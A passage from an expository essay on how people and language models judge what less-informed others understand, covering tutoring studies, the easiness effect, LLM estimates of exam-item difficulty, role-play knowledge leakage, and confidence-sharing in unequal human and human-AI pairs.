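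For a factor of 8, Δ is 3 and the bound is *H* + 8 bits. Suppose there are about a million possible messages, but the speaker's expectations have an entropy of only 5 bits, the same as a choice among 32 equally likely messages. With identical expectations, the two people would need about 5 bits on average. With the mismatch they need at most 13, including 6 added by the mismatch. If they ignored their expectations and numbered all the messages, they would need 20. Raising the permitted mismatch from a factor of 8 to a factor of 16 adds only 2 more bits to the bound. Some extra bits are unavoidable, since no scheme that always works can guarantee less than *H* + Δ for every set of expectations.

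The added length is modest, but the speaker has to know α in advance. The curse of knowledge amounts to setting α too low, so that she chooses too short a phrase and the listener may settle on the wrong meaning without either of them noticing. Juba and colleagues point out that if the two can check whether the message was understood correctly, the speaker can start with a small α and increase it after each failure. The tangram directors did something similar when they began with "the rabbit" and added detail on request.

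The shared dictionary is a stronger assumption. The proof requires it to be random, and so unrelated to what either person believes. Haramaty and Sudan object that people's beliefs may well shape their dictionary, and experts do tend to coin short names for things they often discuss. Isaacs and Clark's novices also lacked some of the entries, because "the Chrysler Building" meant nothing to them. The formula does not cover missing entries. The experts dealt with these by using ordinary words that the novices knew.

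In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2011) recall earlier proofs that two parties with no shared language can still achieve a goal. One party must be willing to help, and the other must be able to sense progress towards the goal or verify that they have reached it.

### When the matter is an argument or a plan

Both of these conditions were easy to meet in the New York task. Students had no reason to mislead each other, and anyone could tell whether two rows of postcards matched. The novices could also see the landmarks, and they usually had the concepts to describe them even when they didn't know their names. An explanation of an argument or a plan may have none of these advantages.

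A novice who doesn't know which postcard shows the Chrysler Building can look for a pointed silver top, but a novice who can't see why an argument's conclusion follows has nothing comparable to look for. Diagrams and worked examples help because they give both people something to point at. When one person explains a plan to another, both can usually look at the present situation, but not at the later stages or the alternatives that the planner considered and dropped.

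It is also harder to tell whether someone has understood an argument or a plan. In the tangram experiment, the researchers compared the two rows after every round and told the students about any mismatch. Even so, directors did not always trust an "okay". On 35 per cent of placements in the first round, one partner resumed the discussion after the other had accepted a description. Someone explaining an argument often has only the recipient's "okay" to go on. Asking the recipient to apply the argument to a new case is a better test, but it takes longer and the explainer has to judge the answer herself. A plan eventually succeeds or fails, but often too late for the explainer to try again, and a sound plan that the recipient understood perfectly may still fail through bad luck.

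Matching cards also tests only whether the listener understood the speaker. The novice never has to decide whether the expert is right, which is often the main difficulty with an argument. The partners do not have to see the object the same way either. One pair in the tangram experiment never agreed on what a figure looked like, so the director called it "your monk and my machine gun". That name was enough to identify a card, but two people who interpreted a premise that differently would not be following the same argument.

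Differences in rank can also discourage listeners from asking for clarification. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a listener who rejects a description the speaker offered confidently risks offending the speaker and looking incompetent. They cite a study of job interviews in which interviewers often stopped to clear something up and applicants never did. Students puzzling over silhouettes had little to be embarrassed about, but a patient or junior colleague who loses track of an expert's reasoning may find it harder to interrupt.

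Whether the recipient lacks only names or also concepts depends on the subject. A novice who has never heard of the Chrysler Building still knows what a building and a spire are. Some unfamiliar concepts are nearly as easy to explain as a name. A doctor can explain regression to the mean by saying that people who seek help when they feel worst will often feel better soon anyway. Other concepts take far longer to explain because each depends on several more that the recipient also lacks. The formula for mismatched expectations doesn't help with missing concepts. If an idea has never occurred to the listener, his probability for it may be zero, and no value of α can then connect his expectations with the speaker's.

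The experts knew more about New York than the novices did, and they could supply a missing name in a few words. Their success is good evidence that conversation can make up for missing information. It is much weaker evidence that conversation can make up for an inability to follow the reasoning, as with the board-game player who had all the information but could not see why the first player always wins.

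## Tutors and language models judging what learners find hard

Unlike the song tappers, a tutor sits with one learner for an hour or more, hears every answer and can ask any question. If conversation can reveal how much someone has understood of a difficult subject, it should do so in tutoring.

*Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997) tested whether tutors could tell what pupils believed about blood circulation. Blood travels in two loops, one between the heart and the lungs and the other between the heart and the rest of the body, but some pupils imagine a single loop. Eleven undergraduates studying biology or nursing each tutored two eighth graders. Twice in every session, the pupil drew and explained the path of the blood while the tutor drew what she thought the pupil believed.

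Equipment failures left the researchers with 15 usable pairs. They compared what each person drew and said with a list of 38 correct facts. The pupils missed 46 per cent of the facts. The tutors noticed 63 per cent of these gaps, but only 7 per cent of the false beliefs that pupils expressed.

The tutors correctly identified the pupil's overall picture of the system 53 per cent of the time. They were right in 82 per cent of cases when the pupil had the most accurate picture, but in only 15 per cent when the pupil had any other. These percentages are consistent with 30 judgements, two for each pair, with 17 of the pupils' drawings showing the most accurate picture. If so, the tutors were right 16 times, while someone who had never met the pupils would have been right 17 times by assuming that they all had the most accurate picture.

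A pupil's false beliefs are probably harder for a tutor to notice than gaps in the pupil's knowledge, because the tutor has no list of the false beliefs. To look for gaps, she can go through the facts she knows and check which ones the pupil has mentioned. But if a pupil says that blood goes from the heart to the lungs and then to the body, the tutor may hear a correct summary even if the pupil thinks that blood flows from the lungs to the body without returning to the heart.

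Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors’ Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment of Tutees’ Understanding?*, found the same pattern in Germany, and note that a fuller 2004 study by the Pittsburgh team had found it too. The 22 tutors in the German study were biology students, and each tutored one seventh grader. The researchers added a 25-question multiple-choice test in which every wrong option represented a particular misconception, and asked the tutors to predict their pupil's answers.

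| After tutoring | Pupils' actual results | Tutors' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the test | 49% | 58% |
| Wrong answers on the test | 43% | 26% |
| Pupils with a correct picture of the circulation | 36% | 82% |

(The test answers do not add up to 100 per cent because pupils could tick "don't know".)

Tutors who knew more about the circulation judged their pupils more accurately, with correlations of nearly 0.5. Hinds's telephone experts, by contrast, predicted worse than people with less experience. Judging a learner may become easier as the judge's knowledge grows, and then harder once she finds the subject obvious, which would reconcile the two findings. A tutor who is unsure how blood returns from the lungs can hardly notice that her pupil is wrong about it. The German tutors answered only 64 per cent of the questions on their own knowledge test correctly, so many were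 some way from being experts.

Pupils also ended up with a better picture of the circulation when their tutors judged them more accurately (a correlation of 0.59). Herppich and her co-authors take this as a sign that accurate judgement matters for teaching. But the correlation could equally arise because most tutors assumed that their pupils had understood, which would automatically make them more accurate about the pupils who had.

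### Teachers with 13 years of experience

Teaching experience might help where subject knowledge does not. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) compared 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 biology students as tutors. The two groups had similar knowledge of the circulation. The researchers scored each pupil's mental picture of the circulation from 0 to 11, where 10 or more was correct, and scored the tutor's idea of that picture in the same way.

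| | Pupils' average score | Tutors' average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, halfway through | 6.10 | 8.29 | 2.19 |
| Teachers, at the end | 8.05 | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Students, halfway through | 6.88 | 7.92 | 1.04 |
| Students, at the end | 7.84 | 10.12 | 2.28 |

The teachers were no more accurate than the student tutors in judging what pupils understood. By the end, both groups thought the average pupil had a correct understanding. The student tutors became less accurate as the session went on, perhaps because they assumed pupils had absorbed whatever they had just heard. Jeong and her co-authors had suspected the same of their own tutors.

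Both groups felt more confident in their judgements at the end than halfway through. Teachers who thought they had judged their pupil well generally had, but the students' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Experienced teachers are also better than students at estimating how many separate concepts a pupil knows, even if they cannot tell how the pupil fits them together.

According to research that Herppich and colleagues review, teachers in ordinary classrooms are fairly good at ranking their pupils but often overestimate how well each one will do. Ames's estimates were similar: they were in the right order, but every one was too high.

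### "Do you understand?"

The obvious way for tutors to find out what students find hard is to ask them. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, analysed 44 sessions in which three graduate students tutored undergraduates on difficult topics in research methods. About a third of the tutors' questions were of the type "Do you understand?" Students said yes to 57 per cent of these and no to 7 per cent, and did not answer the rest.

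Tutors could learn almost nothing from students saying yes, they understood, because the share of yes answers had a correlation of only 0.07 with exam scores. The share of no answers had a correlation of 0.42, so students who admitted to being lost tended to be the better ones. Students with top grades said yes less often (46 per cent) than those with Bs and Cs (about 61 per cent), although this pattern was only marginally significant.

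Tutors could learn more from answers to real questions. Students who gave more vague, wrong or missing answers tended to do worse in the exam (a correlation of −0.52). But 60 per cent of the tutors' questions needed only a word or short phrase as an answer, and students can often get those right without understanding much.

The students' questions were a weaker guide to what they found hard. Person and colleagues looked for but did not find the pattern Miyake and Norman had predicted, in which people whose knowledge roughly matches the material ask the most questions. Better students asked slightly fewer questions overall, but a larger share of their questions were about causes, reasons or procedures. A tutor might listen for such questions, although they made up only 22 per cent of what students asked.

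Only a tenth of the exam questions dealt with material from the tutoring sessions. The correlations therefore show that students who say yes are no better at research methods than students who don't, but not how often a student who said yes had failed to understand the point the tutor had just made.

Some students presumably said yes out of politeness, since telling a tutor that her explanation has failed criticizes her, but others must have meant it.

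### Why learners think they have understood

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) showed that people often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers.
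3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They had overestimated it more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One plausible reason is that a person who tries to name a capital finds out immediately whether she can. When she tries to explain how a zip works, she can picture the teeth and the slider and mistake the picture for an explanation.

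People may lose confidence in their understanding of a topic without finding a particular gap in it. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. Someone who has just failed to explain how a zip works may become more cautious in rating their understanding of anything.

When a tutor asks a pupil to explain something, both have a chance to notice a problem. Jeong and colleagues had their tutors teach one pupil however they liked, then a second pupil only by prompting them to explain more, without supplying any information. The tutors noticed 70 per cent of the pupil's gaps when prompting, compared with 54 per cent when teaching freely, but still only 13 per cent of the mistaken ideas, compared with none. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the tutors had more practice by the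 second session and only five of the usable pairs came from the first.

A clear explanation can make a listener overconfident. Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues showed this in *When science becomes too easy*, a study that Fradera (2017) describes in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. They gave 73 German adults four health questions from a fictional friend, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each question came with a real article written either for specialists or for the general public. After reading an article written for the public, people agreed more with the claim, felt more confident that they understood the issue and were less likely to say they needed an expert.

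Popular articles differ from specialist ones in more than difficulty. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an earlier experiment that dealt with this by giving readers arguments about the same medical issues, written either with many technical terms or with everyday words in their place. Readers of the everyday version again agreed more with the arguments, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need for an expert.

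Researchers call this the easiness effect. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, also found it in animated videos. Their 179 participants rated studies as more credible, and felt better able to evaluate them, when the video used plain language. A video designed to counter the bias made no difference. The paper also reviews evidence of the effect's limits. In one experiment, it appeared only when the claim fitted what readers already believed. In some others, readers found a text more credible when it included references and details of method.

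Plain language makes an argument easier to follow but doesn't give the reader a new way to check it. A driver who hears in everyday words why heat damages a crank sensor may feel able to tell whether his own is faulty. An answer explained at just the right level can therefore lead people to judge it less carefully, and something similar can happen when an AI system explains a wrong answer well.

### Asking language models which questions are hard

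Exam boards need to know how hard a question is before they use it. According to *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), they usually find out by trying each question on a large sample of students, which is expensive and has to be repeated as courses change. A language model that could estimate difficulty from the text alone would save much of this work, but it would have to judge what people who know less than it does will get wrong, which the tutors found hard.

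Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on four exams for which they had results from real students. They gave each model the question and the correct answer and asked how difficult students would find it. They then compared the model's ranking of the questions with the true one, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

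Here *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the difference between a question's two ranks. This version of the formula assumes no ties. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a score of about 0 means they are unrelated. The teacher Ames, who put her five questions in the right order, would score 1. Her colleague Bell's squared differences add up to 22, so his score is 1 − 132/120, or −0.1. Ames's overestimates don't affect her score, so the formula measures resolution but not calibration.

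| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

(The SAT is a test for admission to American universities.)

GPT-4.1 estimated difficulty best overall. GPT-5 answered more exam questions correctly than any other model, but its difficulty estimates were only slightly better than average. Its estimates were the best of all on the medical exam and among the worst on SAT mathematics, so its ability did not hurt its estimates on every exam.

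The models' rankings resembled one another more than the students' results, especially among the more capable models. This limits the benefit of averaging several models' estimates, because averaging removes errors that differ from model to model but leaves the ones they share. On SAT mathematics, combining the 14 best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker ones then lowered it. On the medical exam, adding weaker models made the estimates worse from the start.

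### Letting the models sit the exams

Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers. If a question that defeats students also defeats models, their failures could indicate its difficulty. To measure this, the researchers used the Rasch model, a standard tool in exam design. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and relates them as follows:

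P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A test-taker has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly when their ability equals its difficulty, β. The chance rises to 73 per cent when their ability is one unit above β and falls to 27 per cent when it is one unit below. If every test-taker attempts every question, ranking the questions by β gives the same order as ranking them by how many test-takers got them wrong.

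The correlation between this machine difficulty and the students' difficulty ranged from 0.13 for medicine to 0.39 for SAT mathematics, with an average of 0.28 over the four exams. Li and his co-authors write that the models' answers were an even worse guide than their explicit estimates. That is true when the answers are compared with the better models' estimates, but the average correlation for the 21 models' estimates was also 0.28.

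These correlations were low partly because most of the questions were easy for the models. In the medical exam, over 90 per cent of the models solved 70 per cent of the questions that students found hardest. The Rasch model cannot rank two questions by difficulty if every test-taker gets both right.

The researchers then told the models to act as weak, average or strong students. Acting as a weak student usually changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4 to 91.4 per cent, while GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing rose from 88.8 to 91.5 per cent, even though the role should have lowered it. Li and colleagues gave little description of a weak student because they wanted to see how the models would interpret the role, and they included no examples of real students' mistakes.

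Each role improved difficulty estimates in some cases and worsened them in others. Averaging the estimates from all the roles worked better, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and the overall average from 0.28 to 0.35. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to the averaging rather than to successful imitation of students. Averaging the same number of ordinary estimates from one model would test that directly.

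They also conclude that models cannot predict their own errors, because a model's difficulty ratings barely distinguished the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The ratings are poor evidence for this because the models were given the correct answers and asked what students would find difficult. Even accurate ratings of student difficulty might not predict which questions the model itself gets wrong.

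### Is this the curse of knowledge?

Li and colleagues call the problem a curse of knowledge, but among the 21 models, those that answered the most exam questions correctly did not make the worst estimates of difficulty. If knowledge were spoiling the estimates, those models should have done worst.

| Average accuracy on the four exams | Models | Average correlation with student difficulty |
|---|---|---|
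| Below 75% | 6 | 0.13 |
| 75% to 90% | 6 | 0.31 |
| 90% to 92% | 5 | 0.36 |
| Above 92% | 4 | 0.37 |

The weakest models were the worst at ranking the questions by difficulty. Llama2-7B, which answered 43 per cent of the questions correctly, had a correlation of 0.04. A model that cannot follow a question has little basis for estimating its difficulty. The estimates improved with ability and then levelled off, with GPT-5 somewhat below the other strong models. Among the German tutors, too, those who knew more judged difficulty better.

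The label "curse of knowledge" better fits another result, that the more capable models' estimates clustered towards the easy end of the scale. These models expected students to do better than the students actually did, a calibration error like the one people make. Ability can help a judge rank questions by difficulty while making her overall estimates too optimistic, much as seeing the answers did in Tullis and Feder's trivia experiments.

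Even so, the study does not show that knowledge caused the optimism. Li and colleagues gave every model the correct answer before it estimated difficulty. Unlike Camerer and colleagues, they had no uninformed group for comparison. A model might rate questions as easy because it can solve them, because it has just read the answer, or because people who write about exam questions rarely describe them as very hard.

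Later studies found similar results. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested models on a large reading and writing exam and measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large errors most. GPT-4.1 again did best, scoring 0.578. All the language models had trouble identifying hard questions, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than students found them.

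*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) asked models what percentage of American pupils would solve each mathematics problem from a national assessment. The correlations between their estimates and the true percentages ranged from −0.14 to 0.14. The estimates improved when models simulated pupils answering the problems. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found promising correlations after training models further to imitate students of different abilities, but it concludes that such models are not yet reliable enough for important exams. Simulating students may therefore require more than a one-line instruction to act as a weak student.

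### Playing someone who knows less

None of these studies covers the models released in the autumn of 2026. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests some of them on a related task. A model plays a character in a scene that contains a fact the character cannot know. In one scene, two people say in Spanish that a mirror is in a warehouse, and a companion asks the model's character, who speaks no Spanish, what they said. Every scene has a twin in which only the hidden fact differs, which allows a kind of comparison that the exam studies lack. If the model mentions the fact from its own scene much more often than the fact from the twin, it is using the hidden information and not guessing.

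Eleven open-weight models revealed what the character could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech the character could not hear at a rate 72 points above guessing. When Zhang asked them separately, most of the models could correctly state what the character had heard and understood, so they had this knowledge but did not apply it.

Among small models, leaks grew with size, rising in the Qwen3.5 family from 14 points in a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points in one with 9 billion. But five of the six leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at 9 points or below. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 26 points to 3 on one test when Zhang allowed it more reasoning. Changing the scene's layout made some models that otherwise leaked little do so more, which suggests that they don't avoid the error reliably. Still,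 the best models mostly avoid it, so greater ability does not have to make the error worse.

Leaving out a fact is probably easier than imitating a lack of skill. A model can play someone who missed a remark by not mentioning it, but to play a pupil who cannot do algebra, it has to make the mistakes that pupil would make and no others. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) describes a similar attempt, in which models continued the spoken reasoning of beginners. The models' versions were wordier and more coherent than the real ones and moved more directly towards a solution. Giving the models more context made this worse, because they used it to settle points that a beginner would have left confused.

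### Teaching well without judging well

Students can nonetheless learn a great deal from AI tutors. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard University. Students learned more from an AI tutor, and in less time, than from a lesson in which an instructor had them work through problems together. The trial covered only two lessons at a highly selective university, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a tutor must be good at predicting what students find difficult.

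Its design explains part of this. The researchers wrote the lessons and gave the tutor worked solutions to follow step by step. People who had taught the course had already decided what to cover and in what order, and a poor sense of difficulty would do the most harm in those decisions.

A tutor also needs to predict less than an exam board does. The board has to estimate how a whole population will do on a question nobody has tried, while a tutor can set the question, see what the student writes and respond to it. A correlation of 0.34 across hundreds of exam questions does not measure how well a model can find the mistake in a particular student's working.

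Students learn from human tutors too, even though the tutors misjudge what students believe. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues considered whether students learn because of the tutor's skill, their own effort or the exchange between tutor and student. In a second experiment, they stopped tutors from giving explanations and feedback and had them prompt the students instead, and the students learned just as much. *Why students learn more from dialogue* argues that tutoring may work mainly by giving students many chances to answer questions, ask their own and respond to hints.

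If that is right, a tutor who misjudges a pupil can still teach her well by keeping her working on the problem. A chatbot that gives her a clear, finished answer removes that work, and the easiness effect suggests she may still feel she has understood the problem.

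## Pairs of observers with unequal accuracy

In many conversations, unlike tutoring, both people have some evidence, neither is certain of the answer, and they have to agree on one. For example, two doctors might look at the same scan and disagree about a shadow. If one is much better at reading scans, they may do better to let her decide than to talk it over.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied this problem with a visual task that requires no special knowledge. Two people saw two displays, one after the other, each showing a ring of six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, and then both learned the correct one.

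The researchers plotted how often each person chose the second display against the true difference in contrast. An accurate observer switches from nearly always choosing the first display to nearly always choosing the second over a small range of differences, so the curve is steep. Its slope, *s*, is the observer's sensitivity. They calculated the sensitivity of the joint answers the same way and ran four versions of the experiment.

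| Pairs | Conditions | Joint sensitivity compared with the better partner's |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Partners of similar sensitivity talked and learned the correct answers | Higher |
| 11 | The researchers secretly added visual noise to the images of one partner, both or neither | Higher when both or neither had noise; no reliable gain when only one did |
| 14 | Partners saw each other's choices but could not talk, and one of them, picked at random, settled each disagreement | About the same |
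| 11 | Partners talked but never learned the correct answers | Higher |

Pairs needed to talk to benefit from working together, but they did not need feedback on their past results. Feedback did not help partners who could share only their choices, presumably because a choice does not reveal whether someone saw the patch clearly or guessed. When one partner was less than about 40 per cent as sensitive as the other, most pairs did worse than the better partner would have done alone.

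### Why a much weaker partner makes the pair worse

Bahrami and colleagues explain these results by supposing that partners share their confidence and nothing else. Let *d* be the true difference in contrast, positive if the odd patch is in the second display. Each observer gets a reading *x*, which equals *d* plus random error with a standard deviation of σ. A smaller σ means better eyesight, and with suitable units *s* = 1/σ. An observer's confidence is *x*/σ, the reading divided by its typical error. The joint sensitivity then follows in four steps:

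1. The partners add their confidences, *x*₁/σ₁ + *x*₂/σ₂, and choose the second display if the total is positive.
2. On average the total is *d*/σ₁ + *d*/σ₂, which equals *d*(*s*₁ + *s*₂).
3. Each confidence varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If the two errors are independent, the total varies with a standard deviation of √2.
4. One observer's confidence averages *d* × *s* and has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the total by √2 puts it on the same scale, so the pair performs like a single observer whose sensitivity is:

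*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

If *s*₁ is the stronger partner's sensitivity and *s*₂ is the weaker partner's, the pair outperforms the stronger partner only when (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 > *s*₁. This simplifies to *s*₂ > (√2 − 1)*s*₁, so the weaker partner needs more than about 41 per cent of the stronger one's sensitivity.

The partners would do better if they could share both their readings and the typical error of each. They could then weight each reading by 1/σ², so a reading with half the error would count four times as much. Their joint sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than *s*₁.

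| How the pair decides | Sensitivities 2 and 1 | Sensitivities 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin when they disagree: (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Always follow the stronger partner | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share confidence: (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 | 2.12 | 1.77 |
| Share all the evidence: √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 2.24 | 2.06 |

Bahrami and colleagues tested all four rules, and only confidence sharing matched the performance of pairs who talked. It predicts that a pair's advantage over its better member rises linearly with the ratio of the two members' sensitivities, with the intercept and slope both 0.71. In the experiment with added noise, the intercept was 0.74 and the slope 0.60.

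A pair can do worse than its stronger member alone, but the loss is modest. If the stronger partner judges a contrast correctly 84 per cent of the time, a partner with half his sensitivity would be right 69 per cent of the time, and together they would reach 86 per cent. A partner with a quarter of his sensitivity would be right 60 per cent of the time, and the pair would reach only 81 per cent.

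### What the partners fail to tell each other

Suppose Vera has sharp eyesight (σ = 0.5) and Tom has poor eyesight (σ = 2). Tom's reading is +3, so his confidence in the second display is 3/2 = 1.5. Vera's reading is −0.6, so her confidence in the first display is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If they go with whoever is more confident, they choose the second display. But Vera's reading is precise enough to show that the true difference is small, so most of Tom's large reading must be error. Weighting each reading by 1/σ² gives 3/4 − 0.6/0.25 = −1.65, which favours the first display.

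Tom has told Vera how sure he is, but a confidence of 1.5 could come from a large reading with a large error or a small reading with a small one. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes this as a loss of information, because partners communicate the ratio of reading to error and the listener cannot recover the two numbers from it.

Vera and Tom are missing only the knowledge of how accurate each of them generally is, which they could learn from a record of past answers. If each multiplied their confidence by their own sensitivity before adding the two, they would get the same answer as if they had shared everything. Bahrami's pairs had little chance to learn how accurate each partner was when the images were degraded, because the noise came and went at random and nobody told them about it. The experiment also cannot rule out that partners shared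 all their evidence and used it badly, although the researchers never heard anyone describe the contrast and its reliability separately.

Conversation may not be necessary when partners are similarly accurate. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained the same gain without interaction by taking the more confident person's answer. *Does interaction matter?* found that this method was as accurate as discussion for partners of nearly equal reliability, but less accurate for unequal ones. Partners who talked considered how credible each other's confidence was. Discussion therefore gives partners some information about each other's reliability, but not enough to protect a pair from a very weak member.

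*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that pairs in Koriat's later studies kept relying on confidence even when the more confident answer tended to be wrong, and in those cases they did worse together than alone.

The 41 per cent threshold comes from one visual task and may not apply to others. *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences* reports a benefit in a smelling task in which the researchers paired half the participants with someone of different ability. That result would still fit the formula if the weaker partners had more than 41 per cent of the stronger ones' sensitivity.

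### Giving everyone an equal say

Partners could avoid the loss if they gave the better observer's opinion more weight. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015), Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues tested whether people in Denmark, Iran and China do this. They found that partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight whatever the true difference in their skill, a tendency they call the equality bias.

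Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes the experiment. The researchers put 98 men into pairs and had each pair do a similar visual task 256 times. When partners disagreed, one of them, picked at random, saw how confident both were and then made the joint decision. The more accurate partner was apparently right in about 70 per cent of disagreements, but he gave way in more than 40 per cent. The less accurate partner gave way in only about half, although he was usually wrong.

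According to the article, the better observer should have given way in 30 per cent of disagreements, since he was wrong that often. This is correct only if he could tell which 30 per cent. If he gave way in 40 per cent of disagreements at random, the pair would be right in 54 per cent of all disagreements, compared with 70 per cent if he never gave way. In practice he could use his partner's confidence as a guide, so the real loss of accuracy was probably smaller.

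The bias persisted when the researchers showed partners how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker one, and when they paid for correct answers. Bahrami, the senior researcher, suggests that people may not want sole responsibility for a mistake, and that stronger partners may not want to exclude weaker ones. People may also simply favour their own opinions, which University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* offers as one reason they underuse good advice. This could explain the weaker partners' stubbornness, but not why the stronger ones gave way so often.

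Larger groups also give their members more equal influence than the members' confidence warrants. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* measured this on a scale where 1 means that groups weight votes exactly as confidence warrants and lower values mean more equal weights. The average was 0.67. People may therefore not let the more competent member of a group decide, even when they can recognise who that is.

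### Combining people with AI systems

A person who decides with the help of an AI system is also part of an unequal pair. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

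| Person and AI together, compared with | Results | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 370 | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 121 | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | 249 | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The size of this loss depends partly on the choice of experiments. The AI was stronger in two thirds of the results, and a collection with more tasks that favoured people would have given a better average.

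Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks, identifying fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and people with the AI scored 69 per cent, so they overruled the AI on some answers it had right. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI scored 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. That judgement matters because people made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed.

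Combinations did worse than the better party alone when people chose between options (−0.27), but slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, because only 34 results came from creative tasks.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used systems that sort cases into categories. In *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. The agents had included 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35).

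The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone. It is −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The margins of error for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so the loss may not have grown. But the update does not support the hopeful trend in the earlier data, where the yearly average rose from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023. Vaccaro and her co-authors checked small samples of the agents' work and warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread designs. The update also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably out of date.

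It also casts doubt on the more encouraging 2024 finding, that when people were the better party, adding AI improved on their performance alone by 0.46. With generative AI, the combination beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger, so the earlier gain may not hold.

Some teams perform better than either member would alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model and a conventional ordering algorithm scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two pairs, a person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. The study covers one kind of decision in three test scenarios. By contrast, members of the public who ask chatbots about symptoms can do worse than the chatbot would alone.

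### How well the pairs model fits

Accuracy on a two-way choice can be converted into sensitivity, so the formula for confidence sharing can make rough predictions about the hotel reviews and the birds. On the reviews, people had about a fifth of the AI's sensitivity, well below the threshold. The formula predicts that the combination will be right 70 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 69. On the birds, the AI had 70 per cent of the people's sensitivity. The formula predicts 85 per cent, and the actual figure was 90. (The second prediction is less reliable, because the birds may have fallen into more than two categories.)

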